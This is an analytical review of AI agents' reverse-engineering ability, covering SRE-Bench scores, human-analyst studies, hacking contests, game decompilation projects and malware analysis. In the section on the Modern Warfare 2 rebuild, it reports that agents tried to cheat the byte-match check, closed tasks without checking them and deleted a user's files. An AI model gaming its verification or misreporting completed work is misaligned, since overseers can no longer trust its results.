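The public results suggest that only the strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, handles protected binaries well. Spence and colleagues compared protected binaries with unprotected ones built from the same settings. GPT-6 Astra scored only 0.10 points lower on the protected binaries, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 4.69 points to 2.50. Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 5.33, the second-highest unprotected score, to 0.32. None of the five weaker models scored above 0.33 on protected binaries.

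The internal results tell a different story.

| Model | Unprotected binaries solved | Protected binaries solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.7% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.2% | 78.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 53.9% | 51.8% |

OpenAI describes Mythos as Fable with fewer safeguards, but their results on the 128 protected binaries differed widely. In the public setting, Fable 5.1 earned 35 points across all of them, enough for at most five full solutions. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about half of its attempts on the same binaries. If the two are the same model, it was able to analyse protected programs, and something about the public setting lowered Fable's score.

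The limits on steps and time are unlikely to be the main reason, because Fable 5.1 averaged 173 steps and about two hours per binary, well short of both. Outright refusals don't explain it either, since ungraded runs don't count towards the 0.32. The harness may be part of the reason, and safeguards might also affect what a model does without making it refuse. The experiment changed all of these at once, so it can't separate their effects. But it weakens the evidence from the public setting that only the strongest model could cope with protection.

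The harness probably also accounts for much of GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement from 31.5% to 55.8%. The model rarely refused, and its public runs averaged 196 of a possible 500 steps. Switching to Codex also raised GPT-5.4's score by 15 points in Chen and colleagues' cipher tests.

Memorization also can't easily explain the internal results for protected programs, since more than half of the mechanisms have no public implementation. The eight combinations of mechanisms were about equally hard for GPT-6 Astra, which solved 83% to 91% of the binaries with each one.

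Protection made the analysis more expensive. In the public setting, GPT-6 Astra's cost per point rose from $2.15 on unprotected binaries to $3.18 on protected ones, a factor of 1.5. The cost rose by a factor of 3.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol and by a factor of 15, to $106, for Fable 5.1.

### What a solved binary costs

Higher spending did not lead to better results. GLM-5.2 cost twice as much per binary as GPT-6 Astra but did not fully solve any. Vals AI found that most of the expensive runs were on protected programs that the agent never solved.

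DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost 50 cents per binary and GPT-6 Astra cost $13.50, according to Spence and colleagues' own figures, although they call GPT-6 Astra the cheapest model per binary as well as the strongest. GPT-6 Astra was the cheapest per complete solution, at about $16 excluding refused runs, compared with about $66 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, $129 for Fable 5.1 and $135 for GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was better value for partial answers on unprotected binaries, at 34 cents per point.

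The internal evaluation cost far more, roughly $566,000 in total. This estimate is based partly on published costs per task and partly on list prices for the text involved. The companies presumably paid less to run their own models.

### From "largely unsolved" to nearly solved

Spence and colleagues described reverse engineering as "largely unsolved" in their abstract of 11 August. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest of the five models they had tested, at 31.5%. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, and they report in the revised paper that it nearly reached a perfect score within four attempts. They still write in the revision that most models struggle, which is true of the public results.

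The increase from 31.5% to 88.0% reflects both a different setting and a better model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available in August, solved 55.8% of the binaries in the internal setting, so about 24 of the 56 points came from the change of setting and about 32 from the better model. The August verdict was too pessimistic even about the models of the time, because it relied on results from one simple harness, which didn't show the limit of what they could do.

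OpenAI's launch announcement makes the same kind of comparison, but it is harder to spot there. The announcement's table lists 88.0% for GPT-6 Astra, 55.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol (a tenth of a point above the paper's figure) and 12.5% for Claude Opus 5. The OpenAI scores come from the internal setting, but the 12.5% matches Opus 5's score on its graded binaries in the public setting. An article on noze.it, a company website, repeats the three numbers side by side.

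A fair comparison with Opus 5 would use GPT-6 Astra's public result, 82.3% of graded binaries or 56.9% of all binaries. That is still a very large lead. But the table makes Anthropic look further behind than it was, since its newer Opus 5.5 reached 82.1% under conditions close to those in which GPT-6 Astra reached 88.0%.

These scores all predate the models in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), released on 9 November. Anthropic says the two are the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable. If their predecessors are any guide, the two could get very different SRE-Bench scores, especially on protected programs.

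## Comparisons with human analysts

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.2% on SRE-Bench, close to the maximum, but Spence and colleagues report no human scores, so the result doesn't show whether the model is better than experts, or by how much. They describe no attempt by an outside analyst to solve any of the binaries, and an expert given a few weeks for each might also come close to full marks.

Evidence about people and machines doing the same work comes from one detailed experiment, in which people used models as assistants, and from several hacking contests that both people and AI agents entered.

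### An experiment with 48 analysts

Basque and colleagues first surveyed 153 people who had used language models for reverse engineering. About a third used them sometimes, and another third often or always. Most (68%) found them occasionally beneficial, 25% highly advantageous and 7% unhelpful. The most common use was summarising what a function does. The survey left out analysts who had never tried a model, so it doesn't measure how widely the profession uses models.

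Forty-eight of these people then took part in an experiment. Half called themselves experts and averaged six years' experience, and the rest called themselves novices and averaged two. Each person worked on two programs written for the study, a server with its own network protocol and an encrypted file manager. Both programs had 26 functions and 400 to 500 lines of code. Participants read the code in IDA and couldn't run it. A plugin gave them a language model for only one of the programs, picked at random.

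Participants had to explain in writing how someone could get the program to reveal a hidden string. Two researchers marked each explanation out of eight, with one point for each of seven facts about the program and one for a fully correct solution. Altogether, the researchers recorded 109 hours of work and 1,517 requests to the models.

The main measure was the understanding rate, the score divided by the minutes spent. With a model, novices' average rate rose from 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute, an increase of 98.55% before rounding. The novices' rate was then no longer significantly different from the experts'. Experts gained so little that the difference could easily be due to chance. They averaged only 4.8 points out of eight, so they had plenty of room to improve.

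Stopping early can raise the rate. Someone who earns three points in 30 minutes has a rate of 0.10 points per minute, while someone who earns all eight in 100 minutes has a rate of 0.08. So novices could have doubled their rate by working faster, without understanding more of the program. Basque and colleagues compare the rates with and without a model, but not the scores. They report scores of 4.79 for experts and 3.12 for novices as coming from work without a model, but these match the averages over all sessions, so they probably include the assisted ones.

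Describing assisted novices as "expert level" also needs some care, because the experiment had only 24 people in each group and could have missed a moderate difference between them and experts. Individual results also varied greatly. Novices made up five of the ten people with the highest rates when using a model, and nine of the ten with the lowest.

### Where the models helped

The models were most useful on standard algorithms, such as common methods of encoding or encrypting data. They gave 85% of these functions a suitable name, compared with 66% for people. This is the most direct comparison of human and machine output in the study, but it covers only 13 functions. The paper gives the p-value as 0.4, presumably a misprint for 0.04, since 0.4 would mean the difference wasn't significant. On the other 37 functions, people were right 65% of the time and the models 57%, a difference that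 wasn't significant.

Experts with a model worked through four of the standard algorithms about 2.4 times as fast as experts without one. But they spent at least three times as long on two program-specific functions, which may be why their overall rate hardly changed. Basque and colleagues interpret this to mean that experts let the model recognize routine code and spent the time they saved on the unfamiliar code.

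Names and comments that people wrote themselves were associated with higher understanding scores, but those that a model inserted directly were not. In the most useful pattern, the model summarised a function and the person then renamed it. Basque and colleagues suggest that choosing a name forces an analyst to commit to an idea of what the function does. Another possible explanation is that people who already understood a function were more likely to rename it.

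Nine of the ten best performers usually asked all their questions about a function the first time they opened it, as did two other people. The ten best also made half as many requests per function as the ten worst. These correlations don't show that asking early or asking less improved performance. People who understood a function may have had no reason to ask about it again.

### Flaws that weren't there

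Wrong answers did limited harm. Twenty of the 96 explanations contained at least one misunderstanding, and these were split evenly between people working with and without a model.

The worst cases came from asking a model to look for security flaws. Three participants reported a nonexistent flaw in the server program after a model suggested it, and they spent far longer than average on the functions where it was supposed to be. Participants who used this feature more also tended to score lower, although they may have turned to it because they were already stuck. One expert said that relying on the model had made him work faster and less carefully, so he sometimes missed important details.

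### One function at a time

Participants could choose GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini Pro, with GPT-4o as the default. All five were at least two years old by late 2026. The plugin's built-in features sent the model one decompiled function and returned an answer. Unlike an agent, the model couldn't open other functions, run the program or test its own guesses.

Basque and colleagues conclude that language models augment analysts rather than replace them. Their experiment supports the claim that models augment novices, but it couldn't test whether models can replace analysts, because no model worked on a program alone.

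Experts spent an average of 67 minutes on each of these programs, while two 2026 agents each averaged seven minutes or less to solve SRE-Bench's small private compressor, a program more than twice as long. This comparison across studies suggests that agents are much faster on small programs, but the tasks were too different to show by how much. The experts had to write an explanation and weren't allowed a debugger, while the agents had to write a decoder and could test it as they went.

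### People against agents

Contests allow a more direct comparison because everyone gets the same challenges and time limit. In a 48-hour event on the training platform Hack The Box in 2025, AI agents competed with about 150 human teams on 20 challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering. The Decoder, a news site, reported that four AI entries solved 19 of the 20 and that the best of them finished in the top 5%. Dataconomy instead reported that five AI entries solved 19, and added that 12% of human teams solved all 20.

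Those percentages can't refer to the same group of teams. If 12% of 150 teams solved everything, about 18 human teams finished ahead of every AI entry with 19 solutions, which would put even the best of those entries outside the top 10%. The 5% may count every registered team, including those that solved nothing. Either way, the agents beat most human teams but not the best ones. The agents' scores also clustered at 19, so the contest was too easy to separate most of them, and the totals don't measure reverse engineering alone.

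Claude's speed was more impressive. Dataconomy reports that Claude solved 11 of 20 challenges in ten minutes and five more in the next ten, in what seems to be the same contest. Anthropic says Claude kept pace with the fastest human team for about the first 17 minutes. Several copies of Claude worked on different challenges at once, so the comparison is between a group of agents and a group of people.

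People helped the agents before and during contests. Claude's operators mostly installed software during its contests, but the team behind another agent, CAI, had spent about 500 hours building its system beforehand. A third entrant spent 17 hours adjusting the instructions for existing agents. In a later Hack The Box event for AI agents only, described in *Neurogrid CTF* (2025), 0ca's agent came fifth with 38 of 45 flags. 0ca solved nothing by hand but restarted the models when they gave up and encouraged them to try something new. This encouragement may matter a good deal, since many of Benkraouda and colleagues' failed runs ended with the agent giving up.

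Many of the newer comparisons involve people who use AI. In *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, Pogorelec (2026) reports for Help Net Security that teams with AI solved Hack The Box's challenges faster, but that the top human team solved more of them. Help Net Security also reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in Hack The Box's 2026 contest for security teams used agents. Hack The Box's chief executive takes this as a sign that AI appears alongside the strongest practitioners rather than replacing them. The result doesn't show how much the agents contributed, because strong teams may be quicker to adopt new tools. But because so many top teams use agents, contest rankings are becoming a poor measure of what people can do without AI.

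### DEF CON and Flare-On

AI took longer to make progress in harder contests. *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), published in April by the security consultancy Include Security, says that AI couldn't solve most challenges by itself at the hxp contest or at DEF CON, one of the most prestigious contests. At DEF CON in August 2025, teams that relied heavily on language models solved two challenges. By that December, models could apparently solve hxp's cryptography challenges unaided. None of these results is broken out for reverse engineering, and all of them predate the models that did best on SRE-Bench. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since beaten the hardest simulated network that the UK's AI Security Institute had built to test hacking ability. Results from 2025 are therefore a poor guide to how a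 current agent would do at DEF CON.

Flare-On would be a better match for the question, because it is an annual contest devoted to reverse engineering. Google's FLARE malware analysts run it, and people have several weeks to solve a series of increasingly difficult puzzles. Harbour (2025), in *FLARE-On 12 Challenge Solutions*, gives these figures for the 2025 contest, about a day before it closed:

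| Stage reached | People |
|---|---|
| Registered | 4,139 |
| Solved at least one puzzle | 2,412 |
| Solved all nine | 273 |

Only about one in nine of those who solved at least one puzzle solved them all. *Sierra Flare* (2025) is by one finisher, who took 4 days, 21 hours and 33 minutes and thought the puzzles were a little easier than the previous year's. That is presumably elapsed time, including sleep, rather than hours worked.

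Harbour's figures don't distinguish people who used AI from people who didn't, and there was no separate ranking for agents, but they still give a rough measure of human performance. Only 273 people had solved all nine puzzles by then, and an agent that did so unaided would have matched them. But the organisers published the puzzles and full solutions after the contest, so an agent's result wouldn't mean much unless it entered while a contest was running.

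### How long experts need

Another way to compare models with people is to rate each task by how long an expert needs to complete it, then see how long a task a model can complete. Cybench rates each challenge by the time the first team took to solve it in a contest. These are real human times, but each is the fastest of many, and several people may have worked together, so a typical expert working alone would usually need longer.

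Estimates by the people who design the tasks are less reliable. Basque and colleagues had 13 specialists and some novice volunteers help them judge the difficulty of their two programs. They estimated that experts could solve them within an hour and novices within two, apparently per program. Experts spent 67 minutes on each program and novices 70, but experts earned only 60% of the points on average and novices 39%, so many participants had stopped well before they understood the whole program. How long they would have needed to finish is unknown, so these times don't confirm the estimates.

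A participant's pay can affect when they stop. Basque and colleagues gave everyone who completed both sessions a $50 gift card, whether or not their solutions were correct. After more than two hours of work, participants therefore had little financial reason to spend another hour on the last few points. A model running at maximum effort with no budget limit, as in SRE-Bench's internal tests, is not subject to a similar incentive to stop.

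### A fair test

A human baseline for SRE-Bench would start by giving people the same binaries, graders and instructions as the models, including the extra sentence about the malware grader if the models had it. People should have all the tools the agents have, plus any others they normally use, such as IDA. They should work on computers that the researchers supervise, without AI, and get no feedback on their scores until they submit. A second group could work with AI, to show whether an expert still adds anything to what the agent does alone.

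The researchers should choose experts by their record rather than by how they describe themselves. One reasonable requirement would be having finished a Flare-On contest without AI. Each expert would get only one build of any program, because solving one would make the others much easier. The researchers could pay by the hour, so that nobody lost money by persisting, and add a bonus for each point earned.

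Time limits should be long enough for experts to finish, perhaps several weeks. Recording scores at regular intervals would let researchers compare people and agents after an hour, a day and a week, without choosing one limit in advance. They would also have to include people who gave up, because leaving them out would make experts look faster than they are.

Comparisons should also match the number of attempts. GPT-6 Astra's 88.0% for one attempt should be compared with a single expert's result. Its 99.2% for repeated attempts should be compared with the share of binaries that at least one of four experts solved.

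Such a test would be expensive but feasible. Suppose each expert needed 73 hours per program, the earlier estimate for reading one in full. Assigning three experts to each of the 19 programs would then take about 4,200 hours in total, less than the benchmark took to build. At $100 an hour, that would cost about $416,000, compared with roughly $566,000 for the internal tests of the models. Writing and testing a solution would take additional time, but researchers could start with a sample of the programs.

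Even then, SRE-Bench might be too easy to show which side was more accurate, because experts with enough time might also solve nearly everything.

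## Reports from practice

Antivirus teams, security researchers and volunteers who rebuild old games have published accounts of using AI agents on real software. The programs they study are often much larger than those in benchmarks and were not written as test problems. But the people reporting results usually chose the program, set up the agents and checked the output themselves, so the value of a report depends heavily on how they checked the output.

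### Three months on a first-person shooter

Heumann (2026), in *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, describes using agents to rebuild the C++ source code of a popular first-person shooter, with help from several other volunteers. The post doesn't name the game, but Gach (2026), in *Activision And Bethesda Crackdown On GenAI MW2 And Fallout Projects*, identifies it as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*, which came out in 2009.

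In the first month, three agents rebuilt the code and a fourth reviewed their work. They translated about 80% of the game, which could start, show its main menu and load maps. The code was very readable, and the team thought the project was going well.

Much of the code was wrong. Agents had given functions the wrong parameters, misread how data records were laid out, invented some logic, and removed other logic they considered unnecessary. In one case, they replaced simple reads from memory with table lookups that took orders of magnitude longer. A game can run despite many such mistakes, because a faulty function may cause no visible trouble until a player does something that depends on it.

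The reviewing agent had caught some bugs but not these deeper problems. Heumann blames the lack of a clear definition of correctness. The team also wanted to modernise the game, so a difference from the original could be a mistake or an improvement. When an agent left a comment justifying a change, the reviewer tended to accept the justification instead of comparing the code with the original. This is a reason not to rely on one agent to check another without an independent standard.

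### What the exact check caught

The team postponed the modernisation and added an automatic check for byte matches. CodeReport Global's *AI Agent Code Verification* (2026) explains that the check compiled each rebuilt function with the original tools and compared the result with the shipped game. Addresses in compiled code change when functions move, so the check verified separately that each one still referred to the same item.

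This kind of check rejects most of the first month's errors. Invented logic adds instructions, a misread record usually changes where the code reads data from, and a table lookup can't compile to the same bytes as a simple memory read.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens to rebuild*, the agents at first tried to cheat the check. The team then moved the check out of the agents' control.

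By October, the rebuilt code contained 99% of the game's functions, and 83% of the functions matched the original byte for byte. The agents had rebuilt about 16% of the functions without an exact match. Some of these are probably correct, like the fractal programs in Burk and colleagues' contest, which passed every test without matching. Others may contain the same kinds of errors as the first month's code. The percentages count functions rather than lines, so if long functions were harder to match, the unmatched share of the code is larger than 16%.

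On 30 September, Heumann wrote that 17 agents were working in parallel and that the game was fully playable, with almost all visible bugs gone. This adds little to the evidence, because the game had loaded maps even when much of its code was wrong. The 83% figure is much stronger evidence, although it is the team's own count.

The project used an estimated 600 to 700 billion tokens, though the team lost some of its logs. Tom's Hardware reports that Heumann put the cost at about €1,200 with subscriptions, or more than $200,000 without them. The higher figure would pay for about 2,000 hours of expert work at $100 an hour, roughly a year's work for one person. Volunteers had spent five or six years on many of the other games that AI has recently helped to finish. The comparison is rough, because they were presumably working part-time and many were aiming for a complete match, but it still suggests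 a large gain in speed.

### Other games

Chris Lewis's work on *Snowboard Kids 2*, a Nintendo 64 game, also sped up. A chart described on Willison's weblog shows the matched share of the code rising from 20% to 25% between 3 September and 17 November 2025, then to 45% by 2 December. Average daily progress was about 20 times higher in the second period.

In *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games*, Lewis describes trying to match each function himself and bringing in agents when he got stuck. He later switched to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and let it work unattended, starting with the simplest functions. The faster progress that followed therefore came from some mixture of a better model, less waiting for a person and easier work. It would probably slow down once the simple functions ran out.

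A small experiment gives a better idea of the model's contribution. Lewis reports in *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude* that Opus matched five of seven functions that the older Sonnet 4.5 had failed to match. The sample is tiny, and Sonnet might have matched some of the functions on another attempt.

The games *GoldenEye 007*, *Super Smash Bros. Melee* and *Halo: Combat Evolved* reached decompilation milestones in the weeks before TechSpot's October article. Such milestones are hard to interpret when volunteers did most of the earlier work. *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero* avoids this problem by describing a new project, begun with Claude Code, on a 2001 Game Boy Advance game from the *Klonoa* series. The project reached 51%. The second half may well be harder, since such projects have usually stalled near the end.

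*Can LLMs Really Do Matching Decompilation?* is more informative than most progress reports because it also counts failures. Its author ran 60 functions from two real game projects through the same automated process several times. The process matched 74% of them, presumably averaged over the runs, since 74% of 60 isn't a whole number.

For 88% of the functions, the outcome was the same every time, so more attempts would have helped with only a few. GPT-6 Astra's results on SRE-Bench were less consistent, so repeated attempts could raise its score more.

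### Deciding whether a file is malicious

Malware analysts often need a verdict rather than the working code that rebuilding a game requires. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* (August 2025) describes an agent that examines an unknown file with decompilers and other tools, then decides whether it is malicious. The agent also writes a report linking its findings to evidence in the code, so a person can review the decision.

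Microsoft tested the system on two sets of files. Precision is the share of flagged files that were malicious, and recall is the share of malicious files that the system flagged.

| Files | Precision | Recall | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows drivers | 0.98 | 0.83 | 2% |
| Nearly 4,000 hard cases | 0.89 | 0.26 | 4% |

The malicious drivers came from a public database and the harmless ones from Windows Update, so the underlying models could have seen information about them in training. The hard cases were files awaiting a human analyst that none of Microsoft's other automated systems could classify. They were also newer than the models' training data. Recall could have been lower because the files were harder, because the models were less familiar with them, or both, and the test can't separate these effects.

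The figures for the hard cases imply that slightly more than half of the files, about 2,200, were malicious. The system caught fewer than 600 of them and wrongly flagged about 70 harmless files. Roughly half of the files it didn't flag were malicious, so analysts would still have had to examine every one of the unflagged files. But they could have acted quickly on the files it did flag, which no other automated system had been able to classify.

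The precision of 0.89 also depends on the high share of malware in this set. If only one file in 100 were malicious and the error rates stayed the same, about 6% of flagged files would be malicious. The system might make fewer mistakes on ordinary harmless files, but Microsoft's results on hard cases can't show whether it does.

In one of Microsoft's examples, the system correctly identified code that disables antivirus programs but wrongly described another function as a defence against debuggers. A separate checking step marked that claim as unsupported. The verdict was right even though part of the explanation was wrong, so the accuracy figures don't measure how reliable the explanations are.

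Microsoft also states that Project Ire was the company's first reverse engineer, "human or machine", to build a case strong enough to justify automatically blocking a particular piece of advanced malware. This is weak evidence of superhuman performance, because it concerns a single file and Microsoft doesn't say that analysts had tried and failed to do the same. In the larger test, the correct answers presumably came from human experts. If so, the test couldn't have shown that the system was more accurate than those experts.

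These results come from models available in mid-2025. GPT-6 Astra did well on SRE-Bench's simulated malware, but it didn't have to decide whether those programs were malicious, so its results give little idea of how it would do on Microsoft's hard cases.

### Rebuilding Slack, Finder and a backdoor

In November 2026, researchers at the security company Intezer reported that agents had rebuilt source code for the messaging application Slack, Apple's file manager Finder, and a sample of TinyTurla-NG (Zorz, 2026, *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack*). TinyTurla-NG is a backdoor, a program that gives intruders continued access to a computer. The security group Cisco Talos attributes it to a hacking group called Turla.

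Intezer wanted the rebuilt programs to behave exactly like the originals. The code also had to be readable, look like something a person would write, and contain no bundled third-party libraries. Intezer considered the backdoor the hardest of the three and published the most detailed results for it:

| | Original | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| Size in bytes | 291,840 | 296,960 |
| Functions | 1,041 | 1,072 |

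BinDiff, a program that compares the structure of binaries, matched 1,034 of the original functions and rated the two files 92.8% similar. The files also used the same functions from outside libraries.

These figures may overstate how much the agents reconstructed. The agents wrote about 3,100 lines of source code, or fewer than three per function in the rebuilt binary, so most of the functions probably came from the compiler's standard libraries. If Intezer used a similar compiler, those functions would match closely even if the agents had made mistakes in the backdoor's own code.

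Intezer's researchers acknowledge that the similarity score is only "a statement about shape". They checked behaviour separately by translating both binaries into a more readable form and comparing each function with its original. This check is closer than BinDiff's, but it still compares code rather than observing what the programs do. Zorz reports only Intezer's own checks, so the claim that the backdoor behaves identically still needs independent confirmation.

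The rebuilt version of Slack ran well enough for the researchers to add a new feature, an AI tool that completes a user's text. But only the part of Slack that runs on a user's computer is available to download, so the agents wrote their own server, guided by Slack's documentation and network traffic. The rebuilt version is therefore partly a new program that works like Slack.

Slack is also weaker evidence about reading binaries, because the agents worked from minified code, which is still program text but with shortened names and unnecessary spacing removed. Slack's code contained more than 500,000 functions, most of them from third-party libraries, so identifying those libraries would have greatly reduced the code left to understand.

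The rebuilt Finder still didn't fully handle online-only files, synchronisation or actions that depend on other parts of macOS. Intezer didn't publish the time or cost for any of the rebuilds, so readers can't tell whether agents were faster or cheaper than analysts.

Intezer advises vendors to use encryption and obfuscation, which it expects to make reverse engineering harder for agents. SRE-Bench suggests that such measures may not stop the strongest models, since protecting the software barely lowered GPT-6 Astra's score.

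### Connecting agents to decompilers

It has become easier to give an agent the tools that human analysts use. Hex-Rays now provides an official connection between agents and IDA, which Heumann's agents used for almost the whole project. Reverse Engineer Anything, from October 2026, also connects agents to decompilers.

These connections save users from building their own, but weak models did poorly on SRE-Bench even with the same tools as strong ones.

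Heumann tried several harnesses and found that the choice made little difference, although it mattered much more in Chen and colleagues' cipher tests. This may be because the exact check in Heumann's project gave agents the same useful feedback in any harness. But Heumann reports no measured comparison, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed.

### Copyright disputes

Gach reports that X disabled Heumann's video of the rebuilt game because of a copyright complaint, and that a link to the site said to host the code stopped working. Heumann had also removed two earlier blog posts about the project. These removals make the results harder to verify, because outsiders need both the rebuilt code and the original game to repeat the byte comparison.

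That same week, the creator of *Fallout: New York* abandoned the project after receiving what he said was a legal demand from Bethesda. He had used Claude Opus 5.5 to generate a new browser game in the style of *Fallout*, including all its buildings and sounds. The dispute was over Bethesda's intellectual property in the series. Gach doesn't describe the project as a reconstruction of an existing game's code, so it isn't evidence about reverse engineering, although the two disputes are easy to confuse.

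Some decompilation projects try to limit how much original material they distribute. The *Klonoa* project's developer, for example, decided to include none of the game's artwork, sound or original machine code. The reconstructed source code may still infringe copyright. The fair-use ruling in *Sega v. Accolade* concerned compatibility, not publishing a reconstruction of a whole game. Many commercial licences also forbid reverse engineering, so a project may face a contract dispute as well as a copyright claim.

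### Unreported failures

People have little reason to write about an agent that spent a month on a program and produced nothing useful. Nobody knows how many projects failed this way, so a success rate can't be calculated from the published ones. A published project can also look more successful than it is. If Heumann had stopped after the first month, the natural headline would have been that four agents had rebuilt 80% of a commercial game and got it running.

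Recording every function attempted, as in the 60-function test, partly solves this problem. But the success rate could still be unusually high if people chose a project because it suited the agents. The two game projects in that test also had known compilers and an exact check, which an analyst examining new malware would usually lack.

### The human contribution

A project described as "autonomous" can still involve a lot of human work. In Heumann's project, people spent much of the first month improving the setup and writing instructions specific to the game, and they could talk to the agents in a shared chat channel. Most importantly, people recognised that the readable code was wrong and decided that the agents needed an exact check.

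Agents also created work for people. Heumann found that they started new functions before finishing old ones and sometimes closed tasks without checking them properly. According to Gach, Heumann complained online that the agents had deleted his files. Lewis had Claude save each match immediately, in case Claude later damaged its working environment.

None of these reports gives the number of hours people spent. Without that figure, it is unclear how much expert labour the agents saved, or how they would have done with an inexperienced operator. A function that passes the exact check is correct whoever contributed to it, but human help still affects how much of the achievement belongs to the model.

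### Familiar programs

Models may have been trained on a lot of information about the programs in these reports. The *Modern Warfare 2* engine descends from the *Quake III Arena* engine, whose source code id Software published in 2005. That code is very probably in the models' training data. The engine had changed a great deal by 2009, but training on an earlier version would still help an agent recognise functions and choose plausible names.

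Cisco Talos published an analysis of TinyTurla-NG in 2024, so a model could have had information about what the backdoor did before it was given Intezer's sample. Slack's documentation is also public. Like human help, prior knowledge doesn't make a matching function less correct, but it makes the result a poor guide to how well the same agents would handle an unfamiliar program.

### Commercial interests

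Microsoft sells antivirus software and Intezer sells tools for investigating malware, so both have reasons to publicise successful AI analysis. But Microsoft also published an unflattering result, a recall of 0.26 on its hard cases, which makes its account more credible. Intezer gave detailed similarity figures for the backdoor but no comparable measurements for Slack or Finder.

Heumann's team needed three months, up to 17 agents and hundreds of billions of tokens, and about one function in six still didn't match. News coverage can make the work sound easier than it was. *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) states in a caption that AI reverse engineering "is now easy".
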